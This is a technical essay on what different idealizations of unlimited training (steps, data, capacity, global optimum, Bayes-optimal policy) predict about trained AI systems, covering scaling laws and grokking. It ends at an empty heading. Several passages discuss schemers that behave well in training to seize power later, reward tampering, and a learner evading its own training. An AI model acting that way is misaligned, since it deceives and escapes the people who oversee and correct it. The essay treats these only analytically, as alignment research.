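# What different idealizations of unlimited training predict about trained AI systems

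## Training, optima and the five idealizations

Modern AI systems get their behaviour from training, an automatic process that adjusts a large set of numbers until the system scores well on some measure. Training runs for a finite number of updates, on a finite amount of data, with a model of finite size. To predict what very thoroughly trained systems will do, people often reason about an idealization, a simpler case in which one of these quantities is infinite or training has already found the best possible result. People who say "with enough training" or "in the limit" usually mean one of these idealizations but don't name it. Five are in common use, and they assume different things, so two people who both say "in the limit" may be talking about different systems.

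### What training changes

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called parameters. It computes an output from its parameters and an input, such as the image on a screen or a passage of text. A policy is a rule that maps what a system observes to a probability for each action it could take, and a neural network can compute one. The environment is whatever the actions affect and the next observation comes from. In reinforcement learning, the learning algorithm updates the policy after the system acts, using a number called the reward. *Reinforcement Learning* (Murphy, 2024) gives the usual objective as the expected sum of rewards, often with later rewards counted for less.

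A small maze makes this concrete. It has three junctions, and at each the system turns left or right. A right turn at the first junction ends the attempt at a coin, with reward 1. Three left turns in a row end at a chest, with reward 10. A right turn at the second or third junction ends in an empty corridor and brings nothing. Suppose the policy cannot tell the junctions apart, so that it has a single parameter q, the probability of turning left at any of them. Its expected reward is then

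J(q) = (1 − q) + 10q³,

where the first term comes from the coin and the second from the chest.

A gradient step changes the parameters a little in the direction that raises the objective fastest. The gradient is a list of slopes, one for each parameter. Here the only parameter is q, and its slope is 30q² − 1. At q = 0.3 the slope is 1.7, and a step of 0.01 times the slope moves q up to 0.317. At q = 0.1 the slope is −0.7, and the same rule moves q down to 0.093. A real algorithm does not have the formula for J, so it estimates the slope from the rewards of actual attempts. Murphy warns that for the basic method this estimate can vary so much from sample to sample that learning is slow.

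### Where the data come from

In supervised training, the dataset pairs each input with its correct output. A loss measures how far the network's output is from the correct one, and gradient steps lower the average loss. If the dataset held three examples, one per junction, each labeled "left", supervised training would push q upward from the first step, whatever its initial value.

Reinforcement learning has no such labels. The tutorial *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that the agent "does not receive the correct action"; it gets a reward after acting. So the policy has to reach the chest by chance before the chest's reward can affect training. It makes three left turns about once in a thousand attempts at q = 0.1, and about 27 times in a thousand at q = 0.3.

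Murphy writes the probability of a whole attempt as the probability of the starting state multiplied, for every step, by the probability that the policy picks that action and the probability that the environment responds with that next state and reward. Because this probability depends on the policy, *Reinforcement Learning in the Real World* (2026), a survey of statistical problems in the field, labels each expected value with the policy that generated the data. If a policy gives some action probability zero, every attempt containing that action also has probability zero, and the reward it would have brought never enters a gradient step made from the policy's own attempts. With a fixed dataset, the probability of the data does not depend on the parameters. Standard supervised methods assume that examples are independent draws from one unchanging distribution. The survey *Reinforcement Learning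 in High-Energy Physics* (2026) points out that reinforcement learning breaks this assumption because each action shapes the data that come next.

Large language models go through both kinds of training. They first learn to predict the next piece of text in a very large fixed collection, where the right answer is the text that actually comes next. They later go through reinforcement learning, for instance on problems whose answers a program can check. An argument about "unlimited training" of such a model may therefore need a different idealization for each stage.

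### Local and global optima

The expected reward J(q) is 1 at q = 0, falls to about 0.88 near q = 0.18, and then rises to 10 at q = 1. Gradient ascent with small steps follows only the local slope, so it reaches a reward of 10 from q = 0.3 but stays at a reward of 1 when it starts from q = 0.1, however long training continues.

The western edge is a local optimum, a policy that no small change of its parameters improves, though a distant policy may be better. The eastern edge is the global optimum, which means no other policy in the class scores higher on the training objective. Murphy reports a proof that policy gradient methods, which climb an estimate of this slope, converge to a local optimum for many common kinds of policy. The hiker stuck at height 1 in this maze has also reached a local optimum, so the proof does not guarantee reaching the global one.

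A global optimum depends on the class of policies considered. If we move the chest so that the way to it is left, right, left, and leave the rest of the maze alone, the global optimum for policies that cannot tell the junctions apart is q ≈ 0.61, with an expected reward of about 1.8. A policy that could tell them apart would collect 10 every time.

### The five idealizations

*Error Analysis of Deep Learning* (Jiao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) uses learning theory's standard division of the gap between a trained network and the best possible predictor into three errors. Approximation error arises because the network may be unable to represent the best predictor. Statistical error arises because a finite sample does not perfectly reflect the distribution it came from. Optimization error is the gap between the algorithm's result and the best fit to the sample. The paper's basic inequality bounds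 the expected total gap by the sum of the three errors, with the statistical term doubled. Under suitable conditions, unlimited capacity eliminates approximation error, unlimited data eliminates statistical error, and a global optimum eliminates optimization error. None of these idealizations by itself reduces the other two errors, and reducing one error can increase another. For example, a richer class of networks lowers approximation error but can allow more statistical error on a fixed sample.

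With unlimited training steps, the algorithm takes gradient steps forever and everything else stays the same. This idealization doesn't specify the dataset or environment, the size of the network, the starting parameters, how the policy explores, or where training leads. *On the Convergence of Bounded Agents* (Abel, Barreto and colleagues, 2023) uses the standard mathematical definition of convergence, in which a sequence converges if it eventually comes within any chosen distance of some point and stays that close. Endless training need not converge in this sense, and if it does, the point it converges to need not be a good one.

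Unlimited data means that the number of examples drawn from the training distribution (the probabilities with which situations occur during training) grows without bound, so averages over the sample approach the true averages. The idealization does not specify the distribution itself, and a situation with probability zero is still missing from an infinite sample. It also does not specify the size of the network or how well it fits the data. In reinforcement learning, the idealization is incomplete unless it states which policy collects the data.

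With unlimited capacity, the model can represent every policy of interest, or approximate each one as closely as one likes. Jiao and colleagues cite classical theorems that even shallow networks, with suitable components, can approximate any continuous function on a closed and bounded region to any precision. These theorems establish that good parameters exist, but not how much data it would take to identify them or whether gradient steps would ever reach them. Real systems are far from this ideal because they run on finite computers and, as Abel and colleagues stress, cannot memorize histories of arbitrary length.

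Assuming a global optimum means assuming the outcome of training without modeling the process. Much of learning theory does this explicitly; two of the three styles of analysis that Jiao and colleagues compare assume zero optimization error. The assumption is meaningful only if we specify the class of policies, the objective and the distribution. Even then, several policies may be optimal. In the maze, a policy that always reaches the chest scores 10 regardless of what it would do in a corridor it never enters.

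A Bayes-optimal policy is the policy with the highest expected reward under a stated prior over environments, meaning the probabilities someone assigns to them before seeing any data. Murphy defines it by averaging both over what might happen in each environment and over which environment is the real one. If the calculation is exact, the prior determines the optimal way to learn, including how to explore. The idealization doesn't specify the prior or provide any reason to think that a training process would produce such a policy. It also ignores the computation needed to find one, which is feasible only in special cases.

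The Bayes-optimal policy is easy to confuse with a global optimum in the true environment, but the two can differ, as in the original maze. Suppose the prior gives probability 0.05 to a chest behind the three left turns and 0.95 to nothing being there. With only one attempt, the Bayes-optimal policy takes the coin, because the expected value of going for the chest is 0.05 × 10 = 0.5, and the coin is worth 1. It does so even in a maze where the chest exists and the global optimum is to get it. With three attempts, it looks for the chest first, because the expected total is 3.4, against 3 for taking the coin each time. The Bayes-optimal policy is also easy to confuse with what statisticians call the Bayes predictor, which Jiao and colleagues use as the benchmark in their error accounting. The Bayes predictor is the best predictor for the true distribution and involves no prior over environments.

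### Behaviour in training, behaviour elsewhere, and motive

Someone who has stated an idealization properly and worked out which policies are compatible with it may draw conclusions about how the system behaves in training, how it behaves in situations that training did not include, or why it behaves that way. These conclusions need different amounts of support.

Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, recall a well-known case from a video game. The designers rewarded an agent for collecting a coin that always lay at the right-hand end of the level, and the agent learned to run to the right instead of seeking the coin. On the training levels, a policy that heads for the coin and a policy that heads right can take the same actions and earn the same reward. Information about reward on those levels therefore can't distinguish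 the two policies, and neither could a proof that the trained policy is a global optimum there. They behave differently once the coin is moved. Similarly, in supervised training, a pneumonia classifier learned to recognize which hospital had taken an X-ray instead of the signs of the disease.

A system's motive is even harder to determine, because systems with different motives can behave alike in training and in many situations outside it. For example, three systems might all run to the coin wherever it lies. The first aims at coins. The second is a reward-seeker, which chooses actions because it expects them to bring reward. The third is a schemer, which performs well in training in order to gain power later for a goal of its own. An observer could not tell them apart by watching them play.

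A reward-seeker and a coin-seeker might behave differently if they could reach the computer that records their score. Either could then gain reward by changing the process that produces it instead of doing the task, which is called reward tampering or wireheading. A reward-seeker that expected this to work would have a motive for it that the coin-seeker lacks. But tampering alone would not identify a reward-seeker, since a schemer might also tamper if that served its later plans.

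Some definitions depend only on behaviour. *Reward is not the optimization target* (Turner, 2022) calls an agent a "reward optimizer" if it gets a lot of reward and reliably prefers reward without the task to the task without reward, whether or not it explicitly represents reward internally. This definition concerns what the agent does, whereas "reward-seeker" concerns why it acts, so evidence that an agent is one is not automatically evidence that it is the other.

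Much of the disagreement about trained systems concerns these gaps. Certain learning algorithms provably converge to an optimal policy under stated conditions, and some writers infer from such results that enough reinforcement learning will produce systems that pursue reward. Turner replies that the conditions, such as trying every action, never hold in the real world. On the Alignment Forum in December 2022, LawrenceC defended the expectation of reward-directed behaviour on different grounds, arguing that training selects for policies that earn more reward. Turner replied in the comments that "limits have to be well-defined" and that the order in which they are taken needs care. It is hard to tell whether the two sides disagree about the same system until each says which quantity goes to infinity and what stays fixed.

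## How to state which limit an argument uses

LawrenceC argued that training selects for policies that earn more reward. Another commenter objected that developers will not want their systems to exploit flaws in the reward, so they will design training to keep the selection from going that far. LawrenceC answered that the view under discussion, that trained systems don't end up pursuing reward, did not seem to depend on developers stopping short of convergence. It would be a much stronger objection to concede that reinforcement learning run until convergence may well produce systems that care about reward, and to deny only that anyone will run it that long.

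Turner replied that this was part of the reasoning, and added that it often makes no sense to consider the limit for real-world training, because reaching it would mean having overcome every exploration problem. According to Turner, anyone who wants to draw conclusions from infinite data and infinite time has to define the limit and defend it as a reasonable abstraction. They would have to explain what happens when the sun dies, which it will do in finite time. If they answer that we should imagine endless sampling from a fixed distribution, they would have to specify the distribution, since "infinite data" is compatible with any proportion of maze-solving to robot navigation. They would also have to specify whether the agent may stop or modify the learning process, and whether data goes to infinity before time, after it, or together with it.

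Turner aimed these questions at one argument, but they apply just as well to arguments for the opposite conclusion. With two additions they make a checklist:

1. What grows?
2. What stays fixed?
3. From which distribution do the data come?
4. In what order, or at what relative rate, do the quantities grow?
5. Is the claim about all optima, some optima, or the system that training reaches?
6. Can the learner stop or alter its own training?

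### Putting the questions to an argument

The notation π(T, D, N) stands for the policy that training produces after T gradient steps on D examples with a network of N parameters. In reinforcement learning, D counts attempts. A claim about a limit should include which of T, D and N goes to infinity and what happens to the other two. The starting parameters, the learning algorithm and the reward also affect the result, and they are presumably fixed in any argument that doesn't mention them.

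Language models show how much the choice of letter matters. *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (Hoffmann and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes the best network of size N on the whole distribution of text, the network of that size that best fits a sample of D tokens (pieces of text), and the network that training actually reaches after one pass through the sample. Developers never obtain the best fit, because they usually make only one pass. For the network that training does reach, the paper fits this formula for the loss on next-token prediction:

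L(N, D) = 1.69 + 406.4/N^0.34 + 410.7/D^0.28.

The constant estimates the loss that even a perfect predictor would have, since text is partly unpredictable. The other two terms come from finite size and finite data. Chinchilla, the model the paper introduced, had 70 billion parameters and trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, which gives a loss of about 1.94 under the formula. Unlimited data at the same size would lower the loss to 1.77, and unlimited size on the same data would lower it to 1.85. The loss would reach the constant, 1.69, only if both were unlimited. T doesn't appear because more steps in a single pass means more data, so the formula does not cover endless training on a fixed text.

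The two terms add, so this formula has the same limit whether N or D goes to infinity first. The order can matter for other quantities. For example, D/(D + N) tends to 1 if D goes to infinity first and to 0 if N does. The phrase "scaling up" also doesn't specify how fast D grows relative to N. According to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), GPT-3 trained on one or two tokens per parameter, Chinchilla on 20, and the smallest Llama 3 model, with 8 billion parameters, on roughly 1,900.

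For the third question, take the maze with three junctions again, and a policy that turns left with the same probability at each. Suppose some attempts take place in the original maze, where the chest is behind three left turns, and the rest in the altered one, where the route is left, right, left. The policy can't tell the two mazes apart. If half of the attempts come from each maze, the best policy turns left every time. If only one in ten comes from the original, the best policy turns left about 69% of the time. Both samples can be infinite, so the best policy depends on the share of attempts from each maze, which "unlimited data" doesn't specify.

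The fifth question separates claims of very different strength. In the video game with the coin, one example is enough to prove that some optimal policy seeks the coin, but it is false that every optimal policy does. Neither claim settles what the trained agent does, because that also depends on the learning algorithm and the network. Arguments about motives usually depend on a claim about the trained agent, so readers can check whether the argument shows only that some optimal policy has the motive.

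The last question matters because most theorems about learning assume that the algorithm keeps running as designed. Turner points out that even results about finite training would no longer apply if a network could set its own learning rate to zero. An agent may be able to avoid being changed by training even without access to the code. The commenter who had objected to LawrenceC compared such an agent to a person who has never taken cocaine because they know they would get addicted. A learner with that much foresight could avoid the experiences that would change it, and training cannot reinforce what the learner never does. Whether a given system could do this is an empirical question, but an argument about very capable systems can't just assume that it couldn't.

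### The limit of optima and the optimum of the limit

An argument that answers all six questions can still go wrong at the last step, when it moves from a sequence of ever better-placed agents to an agent "at infinity". *General Discounting versus Average Reward* (Hutter, 2006) gives essentially the following example.

An agent can press a button once. Pressing it at time t gives a reward of 1 − 1/(t + 1), which is 0 at the start, 0.5 at t = 1 and 0.99 at t = 99. The agent can press no later than time H, the horizon. Waiting always increases the reward, so the best policy presses at H and gets 1 − 1/(H + 1).

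Now let H grow. Pick any time, say t = 99. Every optimal policy with a horizon beyond 99 waits at that time, and the same holds for whatever time we pick. So the optimal policies converge, moment by moment, to the policy that never presses. In symbols, if π*_H is the best policy for horizon H and J_H is the reward earned within that horizon, then

J_H(π*_H) → 1 as H → ∞, but J_∞(lim π*_H) = 0.

The limit of the optimal policies earns the lowest possible reward. The endless problem has no optimal policy, because whenever an agent presses, it would have earned more by pressing one step later. But good policies for the endless problem are easy to find, such as pressing at t = 99.

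The limit of the optimal policies for longer and longer lifetimes can differ from an optimal policy for an endless lifetime, even when both exist. *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, a theoretical treatment of ideal reward-maximizing agents, gives an example under the heading "Immortal agents are lazy". An agent that works for √l days in a row can then take l days of holiday, and it earns one unit of reward for each day of holiday and none for work. With a lifetime of 110 days, the best plan is to work for 10 days and rest for 100. With 10,100 days, it is to work for 100 and rest for 10,000. The opening stretch of work grows with the lifetime, so the limit policy works forever and earns a total reward of 0. But if we score endless lives by their long-run average reward, this problem does have an optimal policy. The agent can work 1 day and rest 1, work 2 and rest 4, work 3 and rest 9, and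 so on. Working days become a vanishing share of the total, so the average tends to 1, the highest possible value, while the limit policy's average is 0, the lowest.

Such failures don't always occur. Schäl (1975), in *Conditions for Optimality in Dynamic Programming*, studied when the limit of the optimal policies for n stages is optimal, under a convergence condition on total expected reward that covers the discounted case. Discounting fixes the button example if the discount factor stays fixed. If each step of delay multiplies the payment by 0.9, the best time to press is t = 3 for every horizon of 3 or more, including an infinite one. At 0.999 the best time is t = 31, and as the factor approaches 1 the agent again delays pressing indefinitely. Hutter warns that the limit policy for a discount factor approaching 1 can perform very poorly, just like the limit policy for a growing lifetime.

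Norton's *Approximation and Idealization* (2012) illustrates the general pattern with geometry. As a sphere of radius 1 is stretched in one direction into an ever longer ellipsoid, the ratio of its surface area to its volume approaches 3π/4, about 2.36. The shape approaches an infinite cylinder, whose ratio is 2. An argument about very long ellipsoids should therefore use the limit of the property, 2.36, rather than the property of the limit, 2. In other cases there is no limit system. As a sphere grows, its ratio of area to volume approaches 0, but there is no infinite sphere, because no point is infinitely far from a center.

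Similarly, an agent's average reward may never settle to a limit. Suppose an agent receives a reward of 1 once, then 0 twice, then 1 four times, then 0 eight times, and so on, with each run twice as long as the last. Hutter shows that its average reward so far keeps swinging between about 1/3 and 2/3, so "its average reward in the long run" doesn't refer to anything.

Real training is long but finite, so arguments about it usually need the limit of a property as training gets longer. An agent with a very long horizon waits on any early day, just as the never-pressing agent does, but the two differ in what they eventually do and in how much reward they collect. An argument that goes from "the perfectly trained system does X" to "very well-trained systems do X" therefore has to show that X is a property that carries over.

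### Five claims in one sentence

"With enough training it will maximize reward" sounds like one prediction. Each of the five idealizations turns it into a different claim.

- Unlimited steps: with the environment, the network and the starting parameters fixed, the expected reward of π(T, D, N) approaches the highest achievable value as T grows, with D growing alongside it as the agent makes more attempts. The first maze, with a start at q = 0.1, is a counterexample.
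- Unlimited data: among policies of size N, the one that scores best on D attempts, collected in a stated way, comes as close as we like to the best possible score on that distribution as D grows. This holds under standard conditions on the class of policies. It assumes that someone has found the best-scoring policy, and it covers only that distribution.
- Unlimited capacity: for any margin, a large enough network has some setting of its parameters whose expected reward is within that margin of the maximum. The claim leaves open whether training finds that setting.
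- Global optimum: no policy in the class has a higher expected reward in training than this one. Here the words "with enough training" have dropped out, because the claim assumes its result. It is true of any system that satisfies the assumption and gives no reason to think that a particular system does.
- Bayes-optimal policy: the system picks the actions with the highest expected reward under a stated prior, given what it has seen. Such a system can miss the best reward actually available, as when it takes the coin in a maze that has the chest.

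No two of these five claims are equivalent. In the first maze, for example, the first claim is false, the third is true, and the fourth is true by assumption. All five concern how much reward the behaviour brings or can be expected to bring. "Maximize" can also mean "aim at", but a reader who takes it that way is inferring a motive that none of the five claims supports.

### Signs of a mistake

An ambiguous limit is easiest to spot when the argument doesn't name the quantity that grows. Phrases like "at convergence" and "sufficiently trained" leave the reader to guess which of T, D and N has grown. A quick test is to write the claim in terms of π(T, D, N). If there are several ways to write it, the argument may work for one and fail for the others.

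It is harder to notice when an argument changes its limit midway. Suppose someone argues that certain reinforcement learning algorithms converge to an optimal policy if they try everything often enough, that a large enough network can represent a policy that plans for reward in any situation, and that a sufficiently trained network will therefore plan for reward in new situations. The first premise is about the limit of infinitely many training steps, for particular algorithms with full exploration. The second is about network capacity and establishes only that suitable parameters exist. The conclusion is about the policy that training reaches, in situations outside training, which neither premise covers. Combining results takes care even in pure theory. Jiao and colleagues note that joining a theorem about what networks can represent to a guarantee for a trained network requires compatible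 estimates of the statistical and optimization errors.

The same review states the conditions for a theorem about a method that alternates between estimating how much reward a policy will bring and improving the policy. As the number of rounds grows, the policy's shortfall from the best achievable value tends to zero if two conditions hold. The estimation errors must shrink in all the rounds together, with a probability that approaches 1. There must also be a bound on the ratio of how often later policies visit a situation to how often it appears in the training data, a condition known as concentrability. If a later policy can enter a situation that has probability zero in the data, that ratio is infinite and the theorem doesn't apply. Such a theorem therefore can't support predictions about behaviour in situations unlike training, because the concentrability condition excludes them.

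Dismissing an argument merely because nobody can reach its limit is the opposite mistake. In another exchange, a commenter told Turner that nobody would use reinforcement learning if convergence theorems didn't hold to a reasonable degree in practice. The commenter's reason was that engineers put reward in a place because they want an agent that goes there, and they often get one. Turner agreed that the policy reliably reaches the place, but denied that we can infer from this whether it would try to get reward in general. Both points seem right. An unreachable limit can be a good guide to a finite system if the system is close to it in the respect that matters, and sometimes we can measure how close. Hoffmann and colleagues' formula puts Chinchilla's loss about 0.25 above the floor. The formula doesn't describe what the network does on text unlike its training data, or explain why it does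 it.

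## Unlimited training steps on a fixed dataset

In the notation π(T, D, N), this idealization sends the number of steps T to infinity while the dataset D and the network size N stay fixed. Most of the evidence about large language models comes instead from single-pass training, where every extra step also brings new text. If each step processes B tokens, then D = B × T, and a plot of loss against steps is a plot of loss against data with the axis relabeled. Nobody can read off such a plot what would happen if the steps went on and the text ran out. (Reinforcement learning, where the policy gathers its own data, is a separate case.)

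### Steps and data in single-pass training

Liu and Gore (2026), in *Neural Scaling Universality*, argue that the number of steps, not the amount of data, limits pre-training, the stage in which a language model learns to predict text. In their account, part of the loss falls in proportion to τ^(−1/3), where τ is the number of steps weighted by the learning rate (the size of each step). They trace this to the softmax, the function that turns a network's raw scores into probabilities. When one next token is much more likely than the rest, the gradient shrinks as the prediction approaches the right answer, at much the same rate whatever the text is about. The amount of data enters the formula only because it grows with τ when training makes a single pass through the dataset. Once a dataset is large and varied enough, further progress may come from more steps, possibly on the same text.

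The formula fits well. For four language models with between 70 million and 12 billion parameters, the best-fitting exponent for τ lies between 0.31 and 0.37. The exponent for data in Hoffmann and colleagues' formula is 0.28, and a replication puts it at 0.37. But steps and data grew together in all these runs, so the fits are just as compatible with a law in which the improvement comes from more data. Separating the two effects requires training runs that repeat data.

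In *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?*, Chai and Xiong (2026) trained models of 23 to 361 million parameters for up to 16 passes, or epochs, over the same text. Using loss on held-out text, they estimated how many fresh tokens would have helped as much as each repeated token. In the second epoch, a repeated token was worth between 0.87 and 1.02 fresh ones, which supports Liu and Gore. Later epochs were worth much less. After eight epochs, the average repeated token was worthless or harmful in runs with only 5 training tokens per parameter, counting repeats, but still worth about 0.65 fresh tokens in runs with 300. Among repeated runs that could be compared with a one-epoch run on the same text, about a quarter ended with a higher loss than the one-epoch run.

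For half a billion unique tokens, Chai and Xiong's fitted formula puts the lowest loss at 164 million parameters and 5.3 epochs. Beyond that point, within the range they studied, more computation raises the loss, however it is divided between a larger model and more epochs. The models are small, but the result shows that the fall in loss seen in single-pass training doesn't continue indefinitely when training repeats the same text.

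Bordelon, Atanasov and Pehlevan (2024), in *A Dynamical Model of Neural Scaling Laws*, found a similar pattern in a simplified linear model where they could vary training steps, amount of data and model size separately. Early training on a fixed dataset is almost identical to training on fresh examples. The gap between training loss and test loss then grows as the examples repeat. With unlimited steps and unlimited model size, the test loss levels off at a value that depends on the number of examples.

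### What zero training loss leaves open

Suppose the dataset contains half the entries of a division table modulo 97, which is arithmetic on a clock with 97 hours. A network could fit this half perfectly by storing each answer separately or by computing the division, but only a network that computes will get the other half right. The training loss is zero in both cases, so we can't use it to tell which kind of network training has produced. Which kind it produces depends on how the training algorithm moves among solutions that fit equally well, a tendency known as its implicit bias.

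Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017), in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, worked out this bias for a linear classifier, which multiplies each feature of an input by a weight, adds up the results and uses the sign of the total to pick one of two classes. They assumed the data are separable, meaning some choice of weights classifies every training example correctly. The loss on an example falls roughly like e^(−s) as s grows, where s is the total for that example, counted as positive when the answer is right.

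Once the weights classify everything correctly, doubling them changes no prediction but doubles every s, so the loss goes down. No finite setting of the weights therefore has the lowest loss, and gradient descent makes them grow forever. What remains to be found is the direction in which they grow. Each example contributes to the gradient in proportion to e^(−s), so an example with s = 10 counts about 22,000 times as much as one with s = 20. As the weights grow, the examples nearest the boundary between the classes dominate, and the steps move the boundary away from them. The theorem is

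w(t) = ŵ log t + ρ(t),

where w(t) is the list of weights after t steps and ρ(t) stays bounded for almost every dataset. The vector ŵ is the maximum-margin solution, whose boundary keeps the greatest possible distance from the nearest training examples. Neither the starting weights nor the step size affects this direction, as long as the steps are small enough.

The drift is extremely slow. After t steps, the distance between the current direction and the maximum-margin direction shrinks like 1/log t, whereas the loss shrinks like 1/t. Going from 1,000 steps to 10,000 cuts the loss to about a tenth. Cutting the distance to a tenth requires log t to be ten times larger, which takes 1,000^10 = 10^30 steps. At a billion steps per second, that would take about 30 trillion years. An argument that relies on reaching the maximum-margin solution, and not just on moving slowly towards it, therefore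 applies to a system that nobody could train this way.

How fast training converges, and to what, depends on the algorithm and the loss. *Implicit bias of any algorithm* (2020) cites a proof by Ji and Telgarsky that gradient descent with much more aggressive step sizes shrinks the distance to the maximum-margin direction like 1/t, so getting ten times closer takes only about ten times as many steps. In an experiment by Soudry and colleagues, Adam, a widely used optimizer that scales the step for each parameter separately, also fitted all the data but had not reached the maximum-margin direction after two million epochs. Soudry and colleagues also report that gradient descent does not converge to the maximum margin if the tail of the loss falls like a power of s instead of exponentially.

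Even within a single run, more training can improve a model on one measure and worsen it on another. Soudry and colleagues trained an image classifier without regularization, which would have favored simpler or smaller solutions. Between epochs 50 and 4,000, its error rate on held-out images fell from 12.4% to 8.9%, but its loss on the same images rose from 0.52 to 1.18. The loss rose because the growing weights made the network more confident in its remaining mistakes.

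Whether the maximum-margin solution generalizes to new data depends on the dataset. Beck, Levi and Bar Sinai (2024), in *Grokking at the Edge of Linear Separability*, applied the theorem to two clouds of points that differ along one axis and have random noise along d others. When d and the number of examples, N, are both large, endless training approaches perfect accuracy on new points if d/N is below 1/2. Above 1/2, the classifier keeps using the noise forever and its accuracy stays below 100%. Just below 1/2, it can follow the overfitting solution for an arbitrarily long time before moving towards the one that generalizes.

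### Grokking

This kind of delay is called grokking, a term introduced by Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) in *Grokking*. They trained a small transformer, the type of network behind language models, on half of the division table modulo 97. It got nearly all the training entries right within 1,000 steps, but it improved very little on the other entries until step 100,000 and took close to a million steps to get nearly all of them right. On a different table, when the training data was near the smallest amount that worked, removing 1% of the data lengthened the wait by 40 to 50%. On the table of x³ + xy² + y modulo 97, the network only memorized the training entries within the allotted steps, even when it was trained on 95% of the table. Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022), in *Omnigrok*, later produced grokking with images, language and molecules, and eliminated it on arithmetic tasks.

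*A Theoretical Framework for Grokking* (Boursier, Pesme and Dragomir, 2025) gives what is probably the best current explanation. It relies on weight decay, a common form of regularization that shrinks all the parameters slightly at every step. A network with more parameters than it needs usually has a connected set of parameter settings that fit the data equally well. Boursier and colleagues prove that, when weight decay is very weak, training first goes to the point in this set that it would have reached without weight decay. From time 1/λ or so onwards, where λ is the strength of the weight decay, it drifts within the set towards smaller parameters.

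An example with two parameters shows both stages. A model outputs ax₁ + bx₂, and its only training example has x₁ = x₂ = 1 and the correct output 2, so every pair with a + b = 2 fits. If training starts at a = 4, b = 0, gradient descent on the squared error quickly reaches a = 3, b = −1. Without weight decay, training stops there. With weight decay of λ = 0.001, a falls to 1.74 by time 1,000 and to 1.01 by time 5,000 (time is the number of steps multiplied by the learning rate), while b rises until the two are nearly equal and the training error stays close to zero. If the true rule is x₁ + x₂, the model now closely matches it, long after fitting the training example.

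The result depends on the order of the limits. Letting the number of steps go to infinity and then the weight decay λ go to zero gives a = b = 1, while setting λ to zero first gives a = 3, b = −1, however long training lasts. An argument about endless training therefore has to include weight decay even if it is "negligible".

Smaller parameters are not always closer to the truth. If the true rule had been 3x₁ − x₂, the model would have been right after the first stage, and the drift would then have made it wrong. Boursier and colleagues note that their theorem concerns only optimization and doesn't guarantee any improvement on new data. Shrinking the parameters did help in one of their experiments, where they gave a model half the entries of a 20 × 20 grid of numbers whose rows were all mixtures of the same three patterns. The model fitted those entries almost at once, but filled in the rest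 correctly only after its parameters had shrunk for a long time.

Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*, suggest why a rule often needs smaller parameters than memorization does. A network that memorizes must store more for each new example, while one that computes the answer doesn't. So there should be a critical dataset size above which the rule needs smaller parameters and below which memorization does. They tested this by taking a network that had already learned the rule and training it further on a much smaller dataset. Its accuracy on new examples collapsed, which suggests that longer training on a small enough dataset can replace a general rule with memorized answers.

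### The role of weight decay

Weight decay largely determines how long a network takes to generalize after fitting its training data. In *Grokking on the Weight-Decay Clock*, Kim (2026) derives a delay proportional to (1 − β)/(ηλ) for weak weight decay, where η is the learning rate, λ is the weight decay, and β is the momentum, the share of each step that carries over into the next. Halving the weight decay therefore doubles the delay. Kim's derivation is for linear models, but the delay in a network learning modular addition followed the same scaling. Kim also predicts different behaviour depending on whether weight decay shrinks the parameters directly or enters through a penalty in the loss. *A Spectral Theory of Grokking* (2026) reports the same inverse dependence on ηλ across a grid of 84 × 90 settings.

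Weight decay can also be too strong for grokking. *The Norm-Separation Delay Law of Grokking* (2026) describes ten runs at each of eight weight decay strengths λ on a task modulo 97. All the runs grokked at strengths from 0.1 to 1.0, after about 12,700 steps at 0.1 and 2,100 at 1.0. Only three grokked at 2.0, and none did at 5.0. None grokked at 0.01 or 0.001 either, but if the delay grows like 1/λ, those runs would have needed more than 100,000 steps and may have ended too early.

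Grokking doesn't require weight decay. The million-step run by Power and colleagues used none, although in their other experiments weight decay more than halved the data needed compared with most other changes. *Statistical Vignettes on the Grokking Phenomenon* (Gning and Dohmatob, 2026) proves that delayed generalization can occur without weight decay in a model with one weak but informative feature and many noise features. The noise weights adjust quickly and get most training answers right, while the informative weight grows slowly. Training accuracy is already high during this delay, but the training loss can still fall. In the two-parameter example, the model fits the data almost perfectly throughout, and only weight decay moves it. Gning and Dohmatob also find that too much weight decay can keep the model from ever reaching a given accuracy. In their analysis, the limiting accuracy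 on new data is at chance when there are more noise features than examples.

The theorem of Boursier and colleagues excludes classifiers that separate their data perfectly, because without weight decay their parameters grow without bound. Many grokking experiments train such classifiers, and the growth eventually runs up against the limits of numerical precision. In *Grokking at the Edge of Numerical Stability*, Prieto, Barsbey and colleagues (2025) found that, without regularization, the network's scores can grow so large that rounding errors turn much of the gradient into exact zeros. Learning then stops, sometimes before the network has made any progress on new examples. These errors arise because, in standard 32-bit arithmetic, adding a number smaller than 2^(−23) to 1 leaves 1 unchanged. With the softmax replaced by a function that grows more slowly, the same networks grokked without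 weight decay, while their parameters grew substantially. *Grokking Beyond the Euclidean Norm of Model Parameters* (2025) also reports grokking under other penalties, in one case while the usual measure of parameter size was rising. Shrinking the parameters is therefore one of several ways a network can reach a general rule.

### What unlimited steps allow an argument to assume

If we know only that training steps are unlimited, we can assume at most that the training loss gets as low as the algorithm can bring it from the given starting point. That is the lowest possible value in the separable case of Soudry and colleagues, but it was only a local optimum in the maze with the coin and the chest. Predicting how the system treats new inputs requires further premises about the data, the optimizer and the regularization.

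Grokking networks replace memorized answers with a rule, and by analogy, a system trained for long enough might replace a patchwork of habits with a single general aim. The analogy requires that the general aim fit the training data as well as the habits do, and that the optimizer and regularization favor it at the actual size of the dataset. Training must also continue long enough after the data are fitted, which under weak weight decay means a time of order 1/λ. The arithmetic experiments support these premises for arithmetic, where researchers can compare a lookup table with a known rule, but they didn't compare habits with aims. Even if a general aim did replace the habits, it could be the wrong one. In the video game with the coin, "run to the right" is also a general rule, and it fits the training levels perfectly.

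## Unlimited training steps in a fixed reinforcement learning environment

In reinforcement learning, as the number of training steps T goes to infinity, the number of attempts D also grows, while the environment and the network size N stay fixed. Some algorithms provably reach a global optimum in this limit. Most of the proofs concern a Markov decision process, an environment in which the current state and action determine the probabilities of the next state and the reward. They either assume that the agent keeps exploring or show that it does so by itself. Most also assume that each state has its own parameters, so they don't cover large networks, which share parameters between states. Even where a proof applies, convergence can take impractically long.

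### Learning a table of values

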